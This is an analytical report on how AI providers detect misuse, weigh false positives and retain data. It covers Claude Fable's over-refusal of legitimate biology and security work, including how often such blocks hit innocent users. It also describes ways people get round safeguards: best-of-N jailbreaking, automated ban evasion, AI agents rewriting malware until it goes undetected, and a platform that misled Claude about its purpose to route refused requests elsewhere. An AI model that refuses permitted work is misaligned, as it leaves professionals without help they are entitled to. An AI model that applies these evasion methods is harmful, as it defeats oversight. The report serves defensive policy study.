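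OpenAI also looks for signs that banned operators have returned. An X account connected to the second group had posted images that also appeared in an earlier Chinese operation, but OpenAI decided this wasn't enough to prove a link. Its earlier report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), described a probable Russian operation as a repeat offender. After banning the Cambodian scam network, OpenAI took steps to make it harder for the operators to return, but didn't say what those steps were.

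OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, explains that the Russian campaign ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. These employees seem to have written much of the centre's published material, so a provider that looked only at prompts would have seen little of that work.

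OpenAI occasionally publishes a count of the misuse it catches. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to one distillation campaign.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) is more specific about how attackers get around bans. One group tried to use a script that automatically registers premium accounts, passes the phone check and then cancels the accounts. Another used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Google suggests providers look for network data associated with services that combine many accounts or keys. It says it disables malicious accounts but doesn't say how many or how quickly.

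The report also describes a group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software vulnerabilities and test ways of exploiting them. Near-duplicate matching could detect this repetition, though a security company checking its own products might send similar prompts. Google's latest edition, from November, reports that attackers are increasingly using autonomous frameworks with many AI agents.

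Microsoft covers a much broader range of security threats, so AI accounts are only a small part of its reporting. Microsoft (2026) lists theft of AI computing capacity among the threats in the summary of its Digital Defense Report. It says combining data from email, identity, cloud and network systems can reveal attacks that no single source would reveal alone. The summary's key figures cover topics such as phishing and data theft, not misused AI accounts. The previous year, Microsoft said it was blocking 1.6 million automated or fake sign-ups an hour, but that figure covered all its services and does not show how many people were misusing its AI models.

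| Report | Signals described | Time to detect | Returning operators | Number of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Classifier flags, shared proxies, links between accounts | Rarely given; some durations of abuse | Several examples | Given for some campaigns |
| OpenAI, June and July 2026 | Language, network use, matching posts, a partner's lead | Not given | One possible link; unspecified steps to prevent return | Not given |
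| Google, May 2026 | Network data on services that pool accounts | Not given | Examples of automated account replacement | Not given |
| Microsoft, 2026 summary | Combined data from several kinds of system | Not given for AI misuse | Not covered | Not given for AI misuse |

Even when providers publish numbers, those numbers are hard to compare. OpenAI often counts "clusters", and a cluster could contain three accounts or 3,000. A provider that reports more cases than its competitors may have more abuse, detect it better, or just be more willing to publish.

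### What the reports leave out

These reports are good evidence that particular kinds of abuse happen and that providers sometimes catch them. Readers can't infer much from them about how well detection works overall, because providers seldom include how much abuse they missed, how many false alarms they had, or how long detection took.

Anthropic says the cases it publishes are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. It also says that only one case in its September report, a distillation campaign, involved its Fable or Mythos models. The cases don't show whether stronger safeguards on those models kept abusers away or whether abusers who got past them were harder to find.

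A provider's claim to have disrupted an operation also doesn't always mean that the operation has stopped. According to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, Anthropic said it had blocked every malicious activity it identified. In one case, a consultant had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service that covered about 25 million SIM cards. The platform ran on local computers with a local AI model, so banning the consultant stopped further work with Claude but left the platform running.

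The delay before a ban is one of the most important figures missing from providers' reports. In one break-in that Anthropic describes, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so detecting them the next day would have been too late to prevent the takeover.

Readers can sometimes work out the longest a provider could have taken to stop misuse. Russian freelancers began using Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic's report covers activity that the company stopped by the end of August. Anthropic must therefore have acted within about three and a half months, but it could have acted much sooner.

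Providers' reports also mostly omit false alarms, although Anthropic gives one useful figure. It searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so treating every match as misuse would usually have been wrong.

The providers also decide what counts as misuse. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI are in an uncomfortable position because they have to make value judgements for society without democratic oversight. A company that broadens its rules may ban more accounts even if its customers' behavior hasn't changed.

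### What providers could safely publish

Providers withhold detail mainly because abusers can read the reports too, and a list of detection rules would help them avoid being caught. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's June report had studied how Facebook detects fake accounts and planned to keep backup accounts. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rewrote the malware until those products no longer detected it.

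Providers can share such details privately instead. In the dating-app case, Anthropic published some of the operators' web addresses but gave Apple and Google the details of how the apps evaded store review.

That is a good reason to keep detection rules and thresholds secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold totals. A provider could publish the following figures every six months, after a delay:

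- the median time from the first harmful request to the first flag, and from the flag to the ban
- the share of cases that began with an automated tool, an employee, a partner or a public source
- the share of investigations that found no violation
- the number of operations banned, with the number of accounts in each given as a range
- the share of banned operations that the provider found again within 90 days

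Providers would need to keep some of these figures vague. If abusers knew that detection took exactly nine days, they could switch accounts on the eighth. A range such as "one to four weeks" would help them less and still let outsiders see large improvements.

Missed abuse is harder to measure, but a provider could estimate it by comparing two ways of finding operations. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose automated tools find 80 operations in a year, leads from partners reveal 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The tools found 20 of the partners' 50 operations, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all operations, there were 80 / 0.4 = 200 in total. The provider knows about 80 + 50 − 20 = 110 of them, so it missed about 90.

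This assumes the two methods are independent. In practice, both find careless operations more easily, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so the true number of missed operations would be more than 90. The provider would also have to record whether its tools had flagged an operation before the partner's lead arrived, or would have flagged it without the lead.

The rate at which banned operations return needs similarly careful interpretation. If a provider finds that only 5% reappear within 90 days, the bans may be working, or the provider may be failing to recognise returning operators. It could check by having its own testers return after a ban with new accounts and the same prompts.

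## How often does detection flag innocent customers?

Because abuse is rare, even an accurate monitor can flag mostly innocent customers. The share of flags that are wrong grows as abuse becomes rarer.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% per conversation. Each day the monitor flags 90 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 90 / 10,090, or about 0.9%, so more than 99 of every 100 flags are wrong.

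Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise precision to about 8%. Better recall would hardly help, because a monitor that caught all 100 harmful conversations would still have a precision of only 1%.

Test results can hide this problem. *CT0* (2026) describes a system that screens requests with a fast classifier and sends the uncertain ones to a slower model. In a jailbreak test, its precision was 98.4% even though it flagged 14.8% of the harmless requests, because 2,000 of the 2,210 requests were harmful. With the same error rates on the 10 million conversations above, it would flag about 94 harmful conversations and 1.5 million harmless ones, so only one flag in 16,000 would be correct. The harmless requests in the test resembled attacks, so the system should make fewer mistakes on ordinary traffic, but its precision there would still be far below 98.4%.

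### Adding a second check

The provider can send every flagged conversation to a second check, such as a more capable model that reads the whole conversation. If this check keeps 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the wrong ones, 81 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones remain, a precision of about 45%. The provider misses nine more harmful conversations a day, but at five minutes per flag, its analysts' reading time falls from about 840 hours a day to 15.

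This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that terms such as "bomb" and "Nazi party" can set off filters in harmless historical or medical discussions, even though the filters are large models that do more than match keywords. If both checks react to the same words, the second might keep half of the wrong flags instead of 1%. The provider would then have 81 correct flags and 5,000 wrong ones, a precision of 1.6%.

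Two checks built on the same model may be especially likely to share mistakes. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company's classifiers are Claude models with special instructions or training. The activation probe that Cunningham and colleagues tested worked well alongside a classifier because the two made different mistakes. Usage metadata can also provide a more independent check, since signals such as a change of network address don't depend on whether a prompt contains the word "bomb".

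A provider should test the second check on harmless conversations that the first monitor has flagged. A check that wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary conversations might wrongly flag a much larger share of these, because they look most like abuse.

### Messages, conversations and accounts

A small error rate adds up for customers who use a model heavily. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of conversations and its errors are independent, the chance that a customer with 500 harmless conversations gets at least one false flag is

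1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

An innocent customer with 5,000 conversations has an over 99% chance of being flagged at least once. A provider that banned accounts after one flag would eventually ban nearly all its busiest customers.

Converting an error rate per query into a rate per conversation also requires knowing how long the conversations are and how the errors cluster. The production system described by Cunningham and colleagues refused 0.05% of queries. If each conversation contains 20 queries and the errors are independent, about 1% of conversations would include a refusal, which is worse than flagging 0.1% of conversations. If the errors instead all fell in a few conversations where the system refused every query, the rate per conversation would also be 0.05%.

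Alfano and colleagues set their probe's threshold by whole sessions because a single false flag can interrupt hours of legitimate work. Some of the harmless coding sessions they tested contained more than a million tokens, and the probe scored every token.

False flags also cluster by customer. Suppose 1,000 customers have 500 conversations each, and the monitor produces 500 false flags. If the flags fall at random, about 14 customers will get three or more. But if they all fall on 50 customers who work on poisons or network security, each will get ten. A rule that suspends accounts after three flags would suspend all 50, and probably suspend them again soon after the provider reinstated them.

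The probe's results suggest such clustering is realistic. It flagged 5.73% of 750 harmless questions about cybersecurity, about ten times its rate on ordinary coding sessions at the same setting. The Kimi K3 text monitor flagged 2.93% of the questions, also far above its rate on coding sessions. An average across all customers would understate how often these monitors interrupt security professionals.

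### When a flag justifies action

At 10 million conversations a day, the stateful monitor's 4.30% false-positive rate would mean about 430,000 interruptions. That is far too many for automatic bans, but a provider could still use the monitor's score to choose conversations for review.

The difference depends on what a mistake costs. Let p be the chance that a flag is correct, B the harm that an action prevents if the customer is an abuser, and C the cost of the action if the customer is innocent. The action does more good than harm if

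p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

Suppose acting against an abuser prevents $1,000 of harm. If reviewing an innocent customer's conversation costs $2, the review is worthwhile when p is above 0.2%, so even the first monitor's precision of 0.9% is enough. If a ban costs an innocent business $4,000, p has to be above 80%. A precision of 45% after the second check is still much too low. (The dollar amounts are invented.)

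For a request that might help someone make a biological weapon, B is enormous, so a provider may reasonably block an answer even if the request is probably innocent. But this means that some customers with innocent requests won't get answers.

### Biologists and security researchers

Rob Patro, a computational biologist, maintains a program that measures gene activity from RNA data. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5 to help rewrite the program in another programming language. This was a software engineering task, though the program is used for biology. Fable's safeguards immediately flagged the detailed plan and offered to send it to the older Opus 4.8. Patro had already used Opus models for similar rewrites without much trouble.

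Anthropic loosened these safeguards in August 2026. Ana Maria Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut biology blocks by about 85%, though Fable still wouldn't help with sensitive fields such as virology and toxicology. 凤凰网's *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026) adds that the 85% comes from Anthropic's own tests and that limits on professional biology research and drug development remained. The change suggests that Anthropic considered most of the earlier blocks unnecessary. But these figures don't show how many of the removed blocks were false positives, or whether the new classifiers miss more of the dangerous requests.

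Security researchers had similar complaints. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* reports that simple tasks, such as analysing code, set off Fable's filters. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that such restrictions slow down security teams responding to an attack, while attackers face no such limits.

In November, ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) described an engineer who asked Claude Code to look for weaknesses in a product they were responsible for. Claude found one that took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic has an exemption programme, but the engineer objected to waiting several business days, submitting an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. According to KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026), the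 engineer finished the analysis with an open model, GLM 5.3.

These are individual complaints, so they can't show how often legitimate work gets blocked. People whom a block inconvenienced most are the most likely to write about it. But many others probably just rephrase the request or switch models, and a provider that counted only complaints would miss them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

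Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports the number of bans, appeals and successful appeals. The table compares these with figures from Anthropic's January 2026 edition and *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
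| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

In between, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gave 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025.

Anthropic's bans rose nearly eightfold from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, and reversals rose about 25-fold. The share of bans that people appealed stayed around 3.5%, but appeals succeeded about three times as often. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. It may have made more mistakes, become more willing to correct them, or banned a different mix of accounts.

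The figures also don't show how many bans were wrongful. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026 were wrongful, or 0.37% of the total. If people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the number would be about 1.2 million. That is probably too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal, and someone running thousands of fake accounts may open new ones instead. But the 42,000 leaves out innocent people who give up and any whose valid appeals reviewers reject.

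Neither percentage is a false-positive rate, because calculating one would require knowing how many innocent accounts Anthropic monitored. The totals also include bans that may have nothing to do with jailbreaks or stolen keys. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as one reason for a ban.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists government data requests and child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, but not the total numbers of bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI's European reports include enforcement data, but the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions and may record several actions for one piece of content, so treating those suspensions as bans would greatly overstate how many people lost access. Its report for 2024 has a section on error rates,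 which describes staff training and reviews but gives no error rate for account terminations.

For comparison, the European Commission says online platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed through the platforms' own complaint systems. Those decisions include removing or hiding posts as well as suspending accounts, so Anthropic's 10.6% doesn't necessarily mean it makes fewer mistakes.

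### Suspensions by mistake

On June 5, 2026, OpenAI suspended an undisclosed number of users by mistake. OpenAI began investigating at 1:26 p.m. UTC and acknowledged the wrongful suspensions at 3:19 p.m., according to Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026). The problem affected sign-in and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. According to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), the incident lasted 2 hours and 42 minutes, and OpenAI restored the accounts and emailed their owners.

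Some users may have stayed banned because they appealed too soon. Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, complained that OpenAI had restored the accounts of people who waited, but not of those whose appeals it had already rejected. OpenAI's support staff replied that Madbaron's ban came a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed the case by hand, so the ban may not have been part of the same mistake. But they confirmed that they couldn't reopen any appeal after a final decision. A provider that discovers a fault in its enforcement system should reopen every appeal it rejected while the fault was active, because its reviewers may have relied on the same bad data.

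In another thread, *Account Deactivated*, OpenAI's support staff acknowledged that an issue had wrongly deactivated accounts and asked anyone still locked out to open a ticket.

A legitimate usage spike may also have led to a ban. In *Account Deactivated by Glitched Fraud System Post-Incident*, a developer says OpenAI banned their account during a week when a fault made Codex, OpenAI's own software, rapidly retry requests by itself. The developer appealed and received a rejection labelled as coming from AI-assisted support. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that the retries caused the ban. A provider can reduce this risk by checking its list of current faults before it acts on a usage spike.

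Systems meant to protect account owners can also lock them out. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) describes a developer who lost access to a Google account in November 2026 while trying to verify it for Antigravity, Google's coding app. Google said its systems for detecting hijacked accounts had made a mistake, and that the ban had nothing to do with AI use. Most customers have to rely on the appeal form, but this developer got the account back within a day, after millions of people had seen the complaint and someone at Google DeepMind had promised to fix it.

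### From a warning to a ban

A provider can respond mildly when the evidence is weak and save severe responses, such as banning an account, for strong evidence.

| Response | Cost to an innocent customer | Effect on abuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A worrying message | May stop a careless user | A determined abuser learns that the provider has noticed |
| Slowing requests | Delays and some failed requests | Limits how fast a thief can spend | One harmful answer may be enough |
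| Extra verification | A few minutes, or much longer if documents are necessary | Stops people who can't prove who they are | Automated software can't respond |
| Key suspension | Every program that uses the key stops | Ends all use of that key | The thief may have other keys |
| Account ban | Every user, project and key loses access | Removes the whole account | An operator with an account pool moves to another |

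Slowing requests is much more useful against theft than against jailbreaks. At Brucato's ceiling of $1,920 an hour, reducing a key's limit to a tenth of normal would cut the possible loss to $192 an hour, and the owner's chatbot might not need more than that tenth. But somebody using a jailbreak to get a dangerous recipe might need only one request.

Extra verification, or a step-up check, works best when a person is at the keyboard. Google told Sharma's developer and others that it would let more people recover suspended accounts with a text message. A shop's chatbot can't answer a text message, so the provider has to contact the shop's staff and decide whether to keep the key working while it waits. The check can also create new disputes. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from users who had submitted Russian documents. Tech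 Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that one was a paying subscriber in New Zealand and that Anthropic hadn't confirmed nationality as the cause of the bans.

Providers already use several of these steps. OpenAI's report for 2024 describes an automated system that tracks each account's violations and sends warnings. If the misuse continues, OpenAI may disable one service or close the account. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the choice depends on factors such as the severity of the violation and the user's record. Google says it normally warns people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity, then disables only that service, so they keep their email and photos.

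KIberblick explains that under Anthropic's usage policy in force since November 12, 2026, a real-time block doesn't in itself mean that the customer has broken a rule. A classifier designed to block dangerous answers will have many false positives, so if each block counted towards a ban, biologists and security engineers would accumulate violations by doing their jobs. The policy also allows security research on systems that the customer owns or operates.

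A ban can affect many people besides the one who caused it. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a developer's blog post, cites reports of whole organisations losing access to Claude. When only one project or key looks suspicious, a provider can suspend it and leave the rest of the organisation working.

### Why suspending a stolen key hurts its owner

Suspending a stolen key, like a spending cap, stops the owner's requests as well as the thief's. The damage is greater if several programs share the key. For example, if a company uses one key for its chatbot, an email-sorting tool and a nightly report, and a thief copies it from the chatbot, suspending the key stops all three. Employees then have to create a new key, install it in each program and test them. If they don't fix whatever exposed the old key, the thief can take the new one too.

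The provider may also be wrong that a key was stolen. In the earlier example with three warning signs, the chance of theft was about 9%. For each stolen key it stopped, suspending every such key would cut off about ten owners whose keys were safe. When the provider also saw the sequence of calls that thieves use to test keys, the chance rose to 83%, and suspension would cut off about one owner of a safe key for every five stolen keys it stopped.

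Even when a provider correctly suspends a stolen key, the innocent owner loses service. The monitor's precision doesn't reflect this harm, because the suspension counts as a correct detection. A provider can reduce the harm by first rejecting only requests from unfamiliar addresses, so that the owner's software keeps running. This fails if the thief is working from the owner's server. Customers can help by using a separate key for each program and preparing a replacement in advance.

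The provider also has to correct its own records. If a thief used the key to run jailbreaks, the owner's account may have dozens of violations, and an automated system that counts them could ban the owner weeks after the theft ended.

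## How much privacy does detection cost, and can it work with less data?

Some innocent customers lose their service because of false flags. Monitoring also takes some privacy from every customer, because a provider can't look for abuse without examining ordinary requests too. How much privacy they lose depends on what data the provider examines, how long it keeps that data and who can read it.

### What each kind of data reveals

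| Data the provider uses | What it can detect | What it tends to miss | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage metadata only | Stolen keys, sudden spending, some account pools | Jailbreaks at ordinary volumes | Shows when, where and how much a customer works |
| Text that software reads and then discards | Jailbreaks and harmful requests within one conversation | Tasks split over sessions or accounts | Software reads everything, but little remains to leak |
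| Stored embeddings or summaries | Reused jailbreaks, split tasks, coordinated accounts | Details needed to confirm a case | May reveal much of the original text |
| Stored text open to human review | All of these, including abuse discovered later | Anything older than the storage period | Staff, intruders or courts may see confidential text |

Detecting billing anomalies requires the least data. To judge whether an hour's use is abnormal, a provider needs only the average and standard deviation of an API key's usage for each hour of the week, which is 24 × 7 × 2 = 336 numbers. Even these can be sensitive. If a law firm's usage triples every night for two weeks, anyone who sees the figures might guess that the firm is working on a large deal.

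A monitor that checks one conversation at a time needs the text only while it calculates a score. It can follow a long conversation without storing it if the customer's software sends the earlier turns with each new question. OpenAI says its moderation service, which customers use to screen text, keeps no content.

To detect misuse spread over several conversations, a monitor usually has to keep evidence from earlier ones, but it doesn't have to store everything. A monitor that keeps only each user's 30 most suspicious requests, like one described earlier, can delete 99.4% of the requests from a customer who sends 5,000 a month. Azarafrooz's test suggests that using a selection of requests can even work better than using the complete log. However, a provider can't search deleted requests for a jailbreak it learns about later.

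### What the providers keep

The table gives the usual rules for business customers. The Google row and the entries marked 2025 may have changed since then.

| Provider | Storage of prompts and answers | Who may read them | How a customer can avoid storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Software and some staff | Apply for zero data retention |
| Anthropic, most models | None by default, except for features that need it | Software and some staff | Apply for zero data retention |
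| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos 5 to 5.2 | 30 days | Software; a few approved reviewers, for example after a flag | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, if eligible |
| Google, Gemini API (2025) | 55 days | Software; authorised staff after a flag | Google Cloud had separate terms |
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI | Samples, if software finds signs of recurring abuse; up to 30 days in 2025 | An AI model, then staff if necessary | Apply for modified monitoring (2025) |
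| Amazon Bedrock | None for Claude Opus 4.8; up to 30 days for Fable 5 | Software; AWS staff after a flag | An exemption for some customers |

Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists the default retention period for most models as "none", but the company's console labels 30-day retention the standard setting. Customers who need their text deleted should check their contract and settings.

OpenAI and Anthropic both require customers to get approval for zero data retention, and it doesn't cover every feature. For example, if a customer submits a batch of requests to run later, the provider has to store them. OpenAI also makes customers with zero data retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies.

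Some records remain even under these contracts. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so an account with eleven blocked requests can still look suspicious after the text is gone. These results don't help detect a task split into parts that all had low scores. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, the company may keep the text for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report such material.

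Two years is a long time to keep flagged conversations that are usually innocent. The monitor in the earlier example flagged 10,090 conversations a day, only 90 of them harmful. A provider that kept them all for two years would hold about 7.4 million conversations, 7.3 million of them innocent. If it deleted every conversation that the second check cleared, it would hold about 132,000.

A zero data retention contract also protects anyone who steals the customer's API key, because the provider doesn't store the thief's prompts either. The provider can still see the metadata, and its classifiers can still block requests as they arrive.

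### What a hashed user ID does

OpenAI and Anthropic let developers tag each request with an identifier for the user who made it. The shop with the chatbot could send a hash of each visitor's email address, so the provider can tell visitors apart without learning who they are. If one visitor keeps trying jailbreaks, the provider can block that visitor and leave the chatbot running for everyone else.

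A plain hash of an email address gives weak protection, because anyone with a list of a billion addresses can hash them all within seconds and look for matches. A developer can prevent this by mixing a secret into each hash. But if every developer uses a different secret, the same person has a different identifier in every app. This is good for privacy, but the provider can't use the identifiers to recognise an abuser who moves from one app to another.

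### Stricter terms for the strongest models

Under the rule in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, customers of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had to accept at least 30 days of data storage from June 9, 2026, on every platform that offered the models. The rule now also applies to versions 5.1 and 5.2, although some customers are exempt.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites two kinds of attack as reasons for retaining data. In best-of-N jailbreaking, someone tries hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns may become visible only when classifiers can analyze many requests together. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. Approved reviewers can see it only through a controlled process, for example after a flag, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter.

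Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic said the rule could harm its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". OpenAI soon offered customers an alternative. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on August 19, previews Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across conversations without letting OpenAI's staff read them.

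In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar system that keeps the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. Anthropic was therefore willing, at least for customers it trusted, to go without storage that it had called essential a few weeks earlier.

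The change, which CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* called a reversal, was only partial. Customers without the new system or an exemption still have to accept 30 days' storage. The new system also stores data, so the two companies now agree that a provider's monitoring requires keeping some data. They disagree much less than before about who should hold it.

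OpenAI also reserves the right to make a model unavailable under zero data retention for a particular customer, after giving written notice. It may then keep that customer's text encrypted, with no human review unless the law requires it. Alternatively, it may keep the text that its classifiers flag and let staff read it, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk.

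### Is 30 days long enough?

Detecting best-of-N jailbreaking probably requires keeping text for much less than 30 days, because software can send hundreds of variations of a prompt in minutes. A provider could catch most such attacks by keeping text for a day.

Stolen keys require longer log retention. Suppose a thief uses a key for three weeks. If the provider discovers the theft on the last day, a 30-day log covers all three weeks and a seven-day log covers only the last one. If the provider discovers it two weeks after the thief stops, the 30-day log covers the last 16 of the 21 days and the seven-day log covers none.

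Slower campaigns can last longer than either period. Anthropic's total for the Alibaba campaign covers May to July 2026, or 92 days, so a 30-day log would cover only about a third of that time on the last day. An attacker can also slow down deliberately. If they split a task into five requests and send one every 12 days, a 30-day log never contains more than three of them.

A provider can look further back for abuse with little loss of privacy by keeping different data for different periods. It might delete ordinary text after a week, keep each user's most suspicious requests for three months, and keep monthly token totals for a year. Anthropic doesn't report how much more abuse it detects with 30 days of text than it would with seven, so customers can't judge whether the extra 23 days justify the loss of privacy.

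### Anthropic's case for keeping some text

Anthropic argues that zero data retention is already helping people evade its rules. In May 2026, its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study chikungunya, a virus that causes fever and severe pain. The proposed experiments would have made the virus better at spreading and at evading the immune system. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but a military institute would carry out the work, so Anthropic investigated.

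This led to the platform mentioned earlier, which gave dozens of life scientists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve access to AI models. The platform used a zero-data-retention service to hide its users' text. Its developers also added a fallback that sent another company's model the requests Claude would refuse, and Claude wrote much of the code. The developers described the work to Claude as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

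Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology requires information about accounts and institutions, and enough stored data to identify misuse. The case partly supports this. A single blocked request would have shown only that someone wanted help with a grant, whereas the investigation uncovered a service designed to get around such blocks.

But Anthropic's real-time classifier had already blocked every exchange connected with the original request, which required no data storage. The platform's developers also used accounts outside the zero-retention service, so Anthropic could investigate at least some of their work under the existing rules. And if the platform sends its riskiest requests to a competitor, Anthropic can't see them however long it keeps its own data.

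The platform's users continued to reach Claude after the bans through partners with zero-data-retention contracts. Anthropic could respond by storing those partners' text. Alternatively, it could check more carefully who the partners' customers are, since it decides which companies get zero retention. Checking customers would affect far fewer innocent people, but only if partners know who their users are and tell the truth about them.

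### What can go wrong with stored text

Privacy advocates have long objected that any large store of private text can leak. A provider that handles 10 million conversations a day and keeps them for 30 days holds 300 million at any time. Keeping them for a week would reduce that to 70 million. Encryption protects the text if someone steals a disk, but not if an intruder gains a reviewer's access.

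Governments and courts can also demand whatever a provider has stored. Anthropic says the government requests it receives may ask for the content of conversations as well as other records. A court order in a civil lawsuit can also override a provider's promise to delete data after 30 days. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT and API outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no text of theirs to preserve.

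The objection about repurposing is that a provider may use data for purposes other than the one it gave for collecting it. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to train on business customers' data without permission. But Anthropic's September report describes researchers' accidental disclosures as valuable defensive information, and suggests that early knowledge of their work could help with advocacy, policy and law enforcement. Many people would support using disclosures this way when the research involves dangerous biology, but it goes further than blocking misuse of a product.

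Investigations also expose the private information of people who aren't their targets. When Anthropic examined the traffic that Moonshot was secretly forwarding, it found private information belonging to Moonshot's customers. One user, who Anthropic believes is probably linked to China's military, had uploaded surveillance records about a single person. An engineer had revealed passwords or other credentials from several large companies, and neither user had agreed to let Anthropic read their data.

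There is less evidence that storage discourages legitimate use of AI APIs. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations of US government mass surveillance. Companies choosing a software supplier may not react as those readers did. For businesses, the more immediate obstacle is usually a contract or regulation.

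Anthropic heard this from more than 100 companies, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Many companies have to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts before another company may hold their data. Some handle privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety, which only certain employees may read. The companies want their data read by people they have trained and cleared. They don't object to monitoring itself, since banks have long monitored their own staff.

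### What data-protection law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a specific purpose for collecting personal data, to collect no more than they need for it, and to keep the data no longer than necessary. The regulation covers network addresses and account IDs as well as prompts, so companies that rely on metadata must still follow these rules.

The GDPR doesn't forbid monitoring for abuse. Its preamble recognises preventing fraud as a legitimate interest, but a company has to weigh that interest against the rights of the people affected. A provider should therefore be able to explain why it needs to keep requests for 30 days and not seven. If a monitor works just as well with 30 selected requests per user, it is harder to argue that keeping every request is necessary.

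The regulation also limits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and in many cases gives the person a right to human review. That right can conflict with a promise that no human at the provider will read the text. The person might have to share the conversation voluntarily to get a meaningful appeal.

Customers can sometimes choose where a provider stores their text. OpenAI customers who want storage outside the United States need approval for one of the company's special retention arrangements. The choice doesn't cover account information or usage metadata, which OpenAI may still process elsewhere.

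Regulated companies don't always need immediate deletion. HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, permits them to store health data as long as they encrypt it, restrict access and record who has looked at it. Anthropic offers a service for health data under this law.

### Grouping conversations with Clio

Tamkin and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described one of the first systems that let a provider study conversations without having people read them. Clio, the clustering tool that Anthropic later used for threat investigations, works roughly like this:

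1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details.
2. The system computes embeddings of the summaries and groups similar ones.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, again without private information.
4. The system discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations.
5. Another model checks the descriptions for private details before analysts see them.

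Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that were writing spam to manipulate search results. The pattern across the accounts broke the rules, although no single conversation did. Clio also revealed attempts to resell access to Claude.

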